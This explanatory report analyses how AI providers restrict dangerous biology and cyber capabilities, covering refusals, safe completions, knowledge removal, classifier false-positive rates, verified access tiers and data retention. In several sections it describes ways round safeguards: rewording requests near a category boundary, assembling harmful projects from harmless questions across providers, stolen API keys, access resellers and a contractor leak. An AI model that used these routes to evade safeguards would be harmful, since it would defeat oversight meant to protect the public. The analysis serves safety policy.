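| Verified access tier | The category is restricted, and which credential opens it | How to apply for the full answer |
| Removed knowledge | The model is weak in this subject | The same, but only if they notice or the provider tells them |

A safe completion can reveal more to an attacker than a flat refusal. When GPT-5 answered the question about pyrotechnics, it openly declined to give the electrical values, which showed which part of the answer OpenAI's policy treats as dangerous. If a model left out the values without saying so, an attacker might not notice, but an honest user might also miss the omission and could mistake a general overview for complete instructions.

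The attacker in that example probably knew that the electrical values mattered. The detail a safe completion leaves out is usually the one the attacker asked for, so the help everyone else gets seems to outweigh the small extra signal to the attacker.

Removing knowledge from the model, as GRAM does, leaves an attacker no boundary to probe. There is no classifier that might catch one wording and miss another, and to the extent that the removal worked, rewording the question doesn't help.

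However, as with a hidden limitation, honest users may not realize that anything is missing. The GRAM model that wrote about tiny robots instead of an alien gave no indication of what had been removed. A scientist who asks such a model about a removed subject could get a plausible but wrong answer.

The provider can solve this by publishing a list of what it has removed. This weakens security only slightly, because knowing that a model lacks virology doesn't help anyone get virology out of it. Anthropic's hidden limits, by contrast, worked best when users didn't know which requests had triggered them. Of the six responses, only removed knowledge could be fully described to users without helping attackers get around it, although anyone who had the weights would then know which subject to retrain the model on.

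### What access tiers change

Access tiers can make a refusal less informative by making it predictable. In Wybitul's scheme, questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Anyone without one can predict from the rule that the system will refuse any question about those proteins. As in simulatable auditing, users learn nothing about the particular idea they asked about from a refusal they could have predicted.

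This works only if the provider restricts the whole category, including the harmless questions in it. Under a single policy, that would block many legitimate requests. In the earlier illustration, a gate that blocked half of all harmless ideas gave attackers almost no information, but it also blocked 4,950 legitimate requests. With tiers, the provider can keep the gate broad and still answer verified users. People who can't get verified would be refused even when their questions are harmless.

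The wording of a request still matters near the edge of a category. An unverified attacker can look for a question about a viral protein that the classifier mislabels as ordinary biology. The attacker still learns from each block that the attempt failed, and may also learn from the notice which credential to forge or steal.

Tiers also change what the provider learns from a block. Suppose the classifiers block 1,000 users, of whom 10, or 1%, are malicious. The provider then introduces verification, and 80% of the 990 legitimate users pass, while none of the attackers do. Those 792 users are no longer blocked, which leaves 198 legitimate users and 10 attackers. The malicious share of blocked users is now 10 ÷ 208, or about 5%.

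Verification could make a provider's monitoring more efficient. With these numbers, which are also invented, investigators would have to look at about 21 blocked accounts to find one attacker, compared with 100 before.

The improvement depends heavily on how many legitimate users get verified. If only 20% did, the malicious share of blocked users would rise to 1.2%, and if 95% did, it would reach about 17%. Attackers who pass verification would no longer be in the blocked group, and they may be the most capable ones, so a provider would need to monitor verified accounts as well as blocked users.

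Even in the example with 80%, 198 of the 208 people still blocked have done nothing wrong. Some will be students or independent researchers who don't qualify for the programme. A block would justify a closer look at an account, but would be a poor reason on its own to suspend it.

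## Can a dangerous capability be restricted without blocking legitimate work?

When Fable 5 launched, the system passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, including many from people who only wanted to understand a lab result. Anthropic has since written that it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The launch didn't fit well with the claim, made by supporters of capability-level access control, that it removes a few dangerous abilities and leaves the rest of the model alone.

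### Why the biology restriction was so broad

Anthropic's classifiers previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer relied on this approach because it was worried about well-resourced attackers who want help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

A narrow filter is weak against well-resourced attackers, who know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. A model's scientific ability also makes more subjects risky. If a model can only repeat published facts, a provider can concentrate on the few that matter most to a weapon. But a model that can carry out a research step could help an attacker in any project that needs that step.

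Anthropic's example involves adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to deliver genes. Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. However, shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the test is only modest evidence of that danger.

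Mowshowitz describes a more worrying result from the system card. In a planning exercise, two-person teams using Mythos 5 took 16 hours to produce work that expert graders thought would have taken 40–95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams of specialists. There were only six teams, and the time saved is an estimate, but the exercise suggests that the model can substitute for specialist knowledge that an attacker lacks.

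None of this explains why Fable 5 should hand over a question about a blood test. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The launch restriction therefore partly reflected what Anthropic could build by June, and wasn't a judgement that nearly all of biology is dangerous.

### What users lost

Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad, but the only block Mowshowitz had personally encountered was on questions about Fable's system card.

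Anthropic's August update suggests that the biology classifiers had often been triggered by people interpreting lab results, trying to understand symptoms or learning biology. Anthropic said these users would see far fewer fallbacks and healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

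Programmers had trouble too. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

These accounts show what kinds of work the safeguards interrupted, but not how much time people lost. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, gives a rough measure of the safeguards' effect. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards on. The two models have the same weights, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap. The benchmark runs were not part of any planned attack, but some of the tasks may involve security work that Anthropic means to restrict.

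### Why most flagged sessions are legitimate

The share of flagged sessions that are legitimate depends on how often the classifiers trigger. Suppose that 0.1% of a million sessions are malicious, which makes 1,000. This figure is an assumption, not a measurement. If the classifiers catch every malicious session, then

share of triggers that are legitimate = 1 − (malicious share of sessions ÷ share of sessions that trigger)

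If they miss some, the legitimate share is higher still, so the formula gives a minimum.

| Sessions that trigger | Number of triggers | Malicious, at most | Legitimate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Fable 5's trigger rate at launch was under 5%. At a 5% rate, at least 99.8% of triggers would come from legitimate sessions if malicious sessions were ten times rarer than assumed, and at least 80% would if malicious sessions were ten times more common.

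At the 5% rate, the system sends at least 49 legitimate sessions to a weaker model for each malicious one. The restriction could still be justified if the attack would be catastrophic and the weaker model is nearly as useful, but it might not be if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

### Classifier errors and categories drawn broadly on purpose

The 49,000 legitimate sessions at the 5% rate come from two groups of users. Some asked about something the provider never meant to restrict, and the classifier flagged it by mistake. Others had a good reason to ask about a restricted subject, and the classifier flagged them correctly because the restricted category includes their work.

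Suppose that 40,000 of the million sessions fall inside the restricted category, including all 1,000 malicious ones, and that the classifier also flags 10,000 sessions outside it. A perfect classifier would eliminate those 10,000 errors, but they are only about a fifth of the legitimate sessions blocked. The other 39,000 are inside the category, and to unblock them the provider would have to narrow the category or give verified users access.

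In cybersecurity, Anthropic published the intended categories when Fable 5 returned in July:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of physical systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
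| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow, apart from some blocks in the safety margin |

Penetration testing is a lawful profession, and Anthropic accepts that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. Penetration testers get blocked because the prohibited category includes their work, so a more accurate classifier would block them more reliably.

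Requests in the safety margin are harder to classify, because Anthropic flags them on purpose but would prefer to allow many of them. As the classifier improves, Anthropic can shrink the margin without changing what it considers dangerous.

A classifier's false positive rate does not necessarily measure how much legitimate work it blocks. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 counts a blocked use as a false positive only if the classifier was not intended to block it. By that definition, a provider that chose to restrict all of virology could block legitimate research in the field and report no false positives.

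### Comparing the published rates

Published figures for the main systems look very different, mostly because they count different things.

| System | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | 0.38 percentage points | Increase in refusals, for chemical weapons only |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | 0.05% | Share of real traffic flagged |
| Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% | Sessions with a fallback, across all restricted areas |
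| Fable 5 in August | About 85% lower | Biology fallbacks, compared with launch |
| Fable 5.1 in September | About 60% lower | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session, compared with Fable 5 |

The 0.05% and 5% figures may be closer than they look. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a classifier, a session with 100 exchanges would have a 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ chance of at least one trigger, or about 4.9%. The Fable classifiers are probably still more intrusive, because most chats are much shorter than 100 exchanges and these classifiers cover more subjects, but we can't tell how much more from these two figures.

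Anthropic's September announcement first describes the 60% reduction as fewer false positives and later as fewer interventions. It attributes part of the drop to allowing users to search for vulnerabilities. Those requests used to be blocked deliberately, so that part of the drop is not evidence of better accuracy.

In August, Anthropic described an 85% reduction in biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, it said the figure applied to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, and that requests about life sciences research would still go to its Opus models. A molecular biologist might therefore notice no improvement, although a student would notice a large one.

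Even after large reductions in the trigger rate, most triggers still come from legitimate users. Suppose 5% of sessions caused a trigger at launch, with biology accounting for 3 percentage points and cybersecurity for the other 2. Cutting the biology rate by 85% and the cybersecurity rate by 60% would lower the total to 1.25%. If 0.1% of sessions were malicious, at least 92% of the remaining triggers would come from legitimate users.

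### Asking for verification on every pathogen question

Wybitul argues that a broad category can be tolerable if relatively few requests fall inside it. He considers a deliberately crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogen biology, and estimates that it would affect 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he puts the rate of wrong refusals by the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers at around 0.5%.

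The estimate comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of a million anonymised conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude. Anthropic grouped the conversations by topic and reported each topic's share of the total. Wybitul searched the most detailed topic labels for word fragments such as "virus", "immune", "genom" and "infect", removed some obvious false matches, such as labels about agriculture, and added up the shares. A similar search for any kind of biology gave 2.98%.

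This is a reasonable way to get an order of magnitude, but the search covered only topic labels, not the conversations themselves. The total may be too high because search fragments such as "neuro" and "cell" match a lot of biology unrelated to pathogens. But the search would miss a question about a virus if its topic had a general label such as homework help.

The choice of customers probably matters more. The data left out business plans and the API, which drug companies and research software are likely to use. It also predates Fable 5, and scientists may ask more of a model that is better at science. Wybitul calls the crude system an upper bound on friction, but that holds only for traffic like what he measured.

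Even if the average burden is small, a few people could be affected much more than others. If 2% of users had all of the affected conversations, and everyone used Claude equally often, those users would need verification for about 42% of their conversations. They would have to verify only once, though, which is much less disruptive than getting a weaker answer every time.

Wybitul's figure for all biology implies that a gate blocking almost all of the subject would affect about 3% of conversations like these. That is compatible with Anthropic's launch rate for Fable 5, which was under 5% for all restricted subjects combined.

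### Harm assembled from harmless answers

Someone can pursue a harmful project through questions that are each reasonable by themselves. A filter that checks each question separately may classify every one correctly and still let the person complete the project, so better accuracy can't fix this weakness in a narrow restriction.

Suppose a dangerous project requires five pieces of knowledge, all of which have legitimate uses. To stop it, the provider must withhold at least one piece, ideally the one that the fewest legitimate users need. If four of the pieces each have 10,000 legitimate users and the fifth has 200, restricting the fifth affects relatively few people. If all five have 10,000, any restriction that stops the project affects at least 10,000 legitimate users. The same problem arises inside the model when dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from ordinary knowledge.

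Wybitul's scheme avoids this weakness only because it closes the whole category to all unverified users, including students with innocent questions.

Anthropic stores traffic for 30 days, which can help it find such combinations later. Since September, it has made exceptions for eligible businesses, which can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until Anthropic's new system for storing data with customers is ready. Those customers get more privacy, but Anthropic can't search their past conversations for patterns it missed.

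Restricting a dangerous capability is harder when people can use models from several companies. Someone can get different pieces of a project from different providers, so each provider sees only part of it, and no part may look dangerous. Withholding a piece then helps only if every provider whose model could supply it also withholds it. The provider of the strongest model still has some influence, because its model may be the only one that can supply a particular piece. This is an argument for restricting a model's new capabilities and leaving alone those that older models already have.

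### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Wybitul expects a fast classifier to be less capable than the model it guards. Such a classifier may be unable to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, even when the model can. It must then give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. A provider that wants to miss nothing has to block every request the classifier can't distinguish from a harmful one, and this includes more legitimate work as the model gets further ahead of the classifier.

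In cybersecurity, even a filter as capable as the model couldn't sort every possible program into harmful and harmless without mistakes, because Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding what an arbitrary program will do when it runs. A filter that lets no harmful programs through must also block some harmless ones. However, the theorem is about all possible programs, so a classifier may still do well on the code that people actually write.

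Anthropic's two-stage system narrows the capability gap between the filter and the model because the first classifier can use some of what the stronger model has already computed about a request.

Wybitul's theoretical design, which has a module for each category, could also detect when the model needs restricted knowledge. The provider would train the model to switch on a virology module whenever it needed that knowledge, and a separate mechanism would check the user's permission when the module came on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would lose the knowledge. The provider chooses when GRAM's modules come on, so the GRAM experiments didn't test this kind of detection.

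### How the boundary has moved since June

Anthropic has moved Fable's boundary in both directions.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with broad cyber and biology restrictions | Most biology goes to Opus 4.8 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with an extra cyber classifier | More false alarms in coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Anthropic retrains the biology classifier | Far fewer fallbacks for health and education |
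| September | Fable 5.1 can search source code for vulnerabilities | Fewer interruptions for programmers and defenders |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 replaces Fable 5.1 | Cyber and biology safeguards remain |

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the classifier still generally flagged dual-use research. This is good evidence that much of what the classifier flagged at launch didn't need to be flagged, since Anthropic narrowed it within two months without allowing the research it was most worried about.

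The September change moved the boundary. In July, Anthropic had wanted to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models couldn't easily find. That rule is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. Its boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, which computers run. This distinction is easier for a classifier to recognise. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary.

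The distinction between source code and binaries is a useful but imperfect substitute for knowing who is asking. Attackers can download the source code of open-source software, and a hospital that wants to check a program it bought may have only the binary.

Test results support Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 find flaws while still restricting exploit development. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so blocking Fable 5.1 from finding flaws would have withheld almost nothing that Opus 5 didn't already offer. Mythos 5.1 was far ahead in the Firefox test, where it produced a working exploit in 98.0% of attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5.

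The restrictions still affect legitimate security work. Fable 5.1 interrupts defensive coding less than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 does. Penetration testing and exploit writing remain restricted. Anthropic listed reverse engineering of malware as benign in its July categories, but in its October guidance it warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on the general models and advises professionals to apply for verification. Malware analysis was also among the tasks older models refused most often in the study of student cyber defenders.

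Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again directs professionals to the verification programmes if they need more access. For these professionals, Anthropic now relies more on verification than on narrowing the restriction for everyone.

### The pause on new releases

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to the passage quoted in Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

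Amodei announced on the same day a separate delay of at least six weeks before Anthropic trains its next model, as Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That delay is due for review in January, while the pause on releases depends on the classifiers.

Amodei didn't specify in his statement whether the classifiers were missing too many attacks or would have blocked too much legitimate work. The two problems are hard to separate, because a provider can usually catch more attacks by widening the safety margin, but this also blocks more legitimate work. With a more capable model, each missed attack is more dangerous, which calls for a wider margin, but users also lose more from each unnecessary fallback.

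In June, Anthropic had dealt with a similar problem by releasing Fable 5 with very broad restrictions. This time it chose to delay its next model. It kept selling its existing models, but even programmers and accountants who had never asked Claude about viruses could not count on getting the new one unless they were in Anthropic's restricted programmes.

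## Can verification keep attackers out without excluding legitimate users?

Before a provider helps someone develop exploits, it would like to know what they intend to do, whether they have the skill to do it safely, and whether the target system's owner has agreed. It can't observe any of these directly, but it can check the person's identity, employer, certificates and past work, which may or may not be a good enough guide.

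### What each check leaves open

Anthropic asks individuals who apply to its Cyber Verification Program for a government photo ID, and may also ask for a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number too. Testing firms that want Red Team Access can also submit a recent credit for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

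| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie | The applicant is a real, named person | Their purpose and skill |
| Business registration | The company exists | Who is using its account today |
| Security certificate | The holder once passed an exam | What they do with the skill |
| CVE credit or bug bounty record | They have found real flaws | Whether they also exploit flaws for money |
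| Confirmation that tests are authorised | The applicant has promised to get permission | Whether the owner of a particular server gave it |

A criminal can have a good record of past work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an intruder, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the intruder had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, this person could have shown a provider proof of genuine payments for reporting flaws.

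Permission to test a system is easier to check than intent, but Anthropic and OpenAI rely on users to keep their word instead of checking permission for each test. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test.

A technical check might help. A customer who links a cloud account to Anthropic's programme has to run a command that shows they administer the account. A provider could require similar proof before letting its model attack a server. But testing firms would then need their clients' help for every job, and an intruder who already controlled a server could pass the check.

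Intent is hardest to judge in biology. Anthropic's misuse report describes a researcher with a credible institutional background who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic doesn't claim that this researcher, or the other scientists in its case studies, meant any harm. It also points out that scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

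Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in technical dual-use work, and that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities. The evidence shows limits to both judging text alone and relying on credentials. A Biopreparat scientist could have passed a credential check by proving their identity, holding a real post and describing the work honestly.

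A provider therefore has to judge the institution as well as the person, which can exclude a lot of harmless research. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### The order to exclude foreign nationals

When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Intent is probably much harder to verify than nationality, which governments record and print on passports.

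A provider can enforce a rule only if it has already collected the facts the rule depends on. Most people who use a chatbot have never shown its provider a passport. A driving licence, which Anthropic accepts as identification for its cyber programme, usually doesn't show citizenship. A company's registration number doesn't show its employees' nationalities, and neither does the key that an automated program sends with its requests. With several weeks' notice, Anthropic could have collected passports, but requiring them would have shut out Americans who don't have one.

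Access to Mythos 5 was restored to particular organisations instead. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, had kept the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had lost access. Sorting by organisation is practical, but it's a poor substitute for a rule about people, because American companies employ foreign nationals and ENISA is unlikely to be an attacker.

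### Access through a contractor

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers the best-documented case of unauthorised access to a restricted model, which didn't involve a customer fooling the verification process. It summarises Bloomberg's report that a handful of people in a private chat group, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group had reportedly used the model regularly since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published.

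Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model through a supplier's environment. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome.

Anthropic could not have stopped this group by vetting the members of Project Glasswing more carefully, because the group got in through a supplier. David Lindner, Contrast Security's chief information security officer, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access too, and that this made a leak almost inevitable.

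Some simple arithmetic supports Lindner's point. Suppose each user independently has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking or misusing access. The chance of at least one incident among *n* users is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance of being involved in an incident in a given year. The chance of at least one incident is then about 2.5% for 25 users, the limit in Anthropic's highest tier, about 7% for the 75 allowed in Red Team Access, and about 86% for 2,000. The 0.1% is invented, but at any similar rate a cap protects each organisation much better than it protects the whole programme. A hundred organisations with 75 users each would almost certainly have an incident among them within a year.

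### Stolen accounts and keys

Developers' programs usually identify themselves to a model with an API key, a long password that works for anyone who has a copy. Anthropic reports that a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other victims. In both cases, the attackers took the keys from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic.

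A thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and the activity appears to come from the owner. A key from a verified account would be worth more because it could also come with reduced safeguards. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) mentions one victim billed $25,000 and another billed nearly $1 million. Okta sells identity software, so it has an interest in publicising such cases.

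Anthropic makes organisations attest to a set of security controls, which get stricter in the higher tiers:

| Control | Defense Access now | Defense Access from 15 December 2026 | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor |
| API keys in the developer console | Must expire within seven days | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
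| Company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Single sign-on, managed devices with malware protection | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone, but a fake website can trick someone into typing in the code. A phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware security key, responds only to the real site.

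The seven-day limit on API keys reduces how long a thief can use one. A key stolen at a random point in its life would have about three and a half days left on average, compared with the three weeks in the ShinyHunters case. After 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting even these keys for Defense Access. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own systems and gets a temporary credential.

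This should make a copied credential much less valuable, but it helps less if the attacker stays on the victim's computer and can take each new credential as it arrives. Anthropic describes criminals who did this with infected machines, which is a good reason to require malware protection in more than the highest tier.

OpenAI has been stricter with individuals. Since 1 October, it has required everyone with individual Daybreak access to use a physical security key whose login secret can't be copied to another device. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. For GPT-6 Cyber, which is available only to approved organisations, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved network addresses. A thief would then need to steal the customer's key and work from inside its network.

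Stronger logins also make honest users more likely to lock themselves out. Someone who loses their security key can recover the account with a saved recovery key, after a 48-hour wait. If they lose every login method and recovery key, they may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the protection.

Attackers can get past identity checks. Anthropic's report describes a criminal group that did so at other online services, partly by taking over sessions that real people had verified.

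### Insiders, resellers and products

None of these login controls stops an employee with a valid key, an approved device and a place on the named team from misusing the model. Background checks may reveal a criminal record, but they won't identify someone with a clean record who later accepts a bribe. Against insiders, a provider relies mainly on limiting the number of users and monitoring what they do.

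An account holder can also sell access, and even perfect verification of the holder does not identify the buyers. According to Okta, unofficial sellers offer AI access for 70–90% less than subscription prices, and buyers include people in countries where providers don't offer their models. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

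Banning resellers doesn't always work. In May, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform for life scientists, but the operator was back within days under new identities. A ban should be more effective in a verification programme, where a new account also requires a new identity document or company record. However, that requirement gives a banned user more reason to steal someone else's document or record.

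Products can pass model access to customers without anyone realising it. Anthropic says the Chinese company Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days. One of these customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. Anthropic believes this user probably had links to the Chinese military. Moonshot used thousands of fraudulent accounts with ordinary safeguards, not verified access, but a verified company could create the same problem by building a chatbot on its account.

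That is why both companies ban unapproved customer-facing use, which Anthropic treats as grounds for removal. OpenAI also bans reselling Daybreak access. Neither company allows reduced safeguards in an organisation's default API project or workspace, so an administrator has to create a separate one. This mostly prevents accidents, because a customer who intends to break the rule can still do so until the provider notices.

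### What nobody has published

Anthropic's misuse report covering December 2025 to August 2026 describes no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of illicit distillation. One extortion group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

This is encouraging but weak evidence about verification. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, few people had access to Mythos during those months, and the three-tier programme opened in October. The report also says groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes, but it gives no success rate for the programmes.

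Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many people it has verified, how many it has rejected, or how many verified users it has later removed for misuse. No verified user of either company's current cyber programme has been publicly confirmed to have carried out an attack. Nobody outside the companies can therefore estimate how much less likely attackers are than legitimate users to pass verification, and that difference determines whether giving verified users a dangerous capability is worth the risk.

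### Who gets left out

Legitimate users may have to wait. Anthropic says reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that access while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

OpenAI offers rejected applicants less recourse. Its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. An explanation could help a fraudster prepare a better application, but without one an honest applicant can't correct a mistake. OpenAI mistakenly removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

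The evidence that providers accept is easier to obtain in some countries than in others. Anthropic's list of accreditations for testing firms includes CHECK, a British government scheme, and assessor status under FedRAMP, a US government programme. A firm elsewhere can use a CVE credit instead. A small firm with none of the listed proofs must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. Even a skilled consultant who works alone can't meet that requirement. There seem to be no public figures on how many applicants fail because certification is unavailable or unaffordable where they live.

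Some people can't apply because of where they are. Daybreak isn't available in every region, although OpenAI says it may expand. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. These restrictions exclude hospital security teams as well as state hackers, and the hackers are more likely to have the money and skill to get around them.

Independent researchers can't apply for either company's higher cyber tiers. This has some logic, because an organisation can run background checks, manage devices and remove an employee's access, while a person working alone has no supervisor. But the rule treats having an employer as a sign of trustworthiness, and an experienced independent researcher may be a safer user than a new employee at a large company. OpenAI says some individuals may get Daybreak Red as an exception, but offers no way to apply for that exception.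 The company is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users, which would help.

### Stored conversations

If a provider can't tell in advance who will misuse a model, it has more reason to monitor people after giving them access. Anthropic's 30-day retention of Mythos-class traffic serves this purpose. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule changed things only for business customers that previously had an agreement for Anthropic to store nothing.

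Members of the Cyber Verification Program must also accept retention, unless their organisation has an exemption. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance of their work in return for models without the usual filters.

The retention policy is a substantial drawback for security testers, whose conversations may describe flaws that a client hasn't repaired yet. A collection of such conversations would be valuable to a thief. Banks and law firms also have legal duties to control who sees certain information. According to The Stack, the policy discouraged some business customers from using Fable 5.

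Anthropic replies that its staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. These protections are sensible, but customers still have to trust Anthropic to apply them and to keep the data secure.

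Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative for large organisations, which the company planned to introduce in phases from the autumn. Customers can store the records in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems still search for misuse, including signs of stolen credentials, but they send the alerts to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then needs staff to handle the alerts.

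Alerting the customer should work well against a thief using its account, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It's less reassuring if someone on the customer's security team is misusing the model, since the alert may go to a colleague or even to that person.
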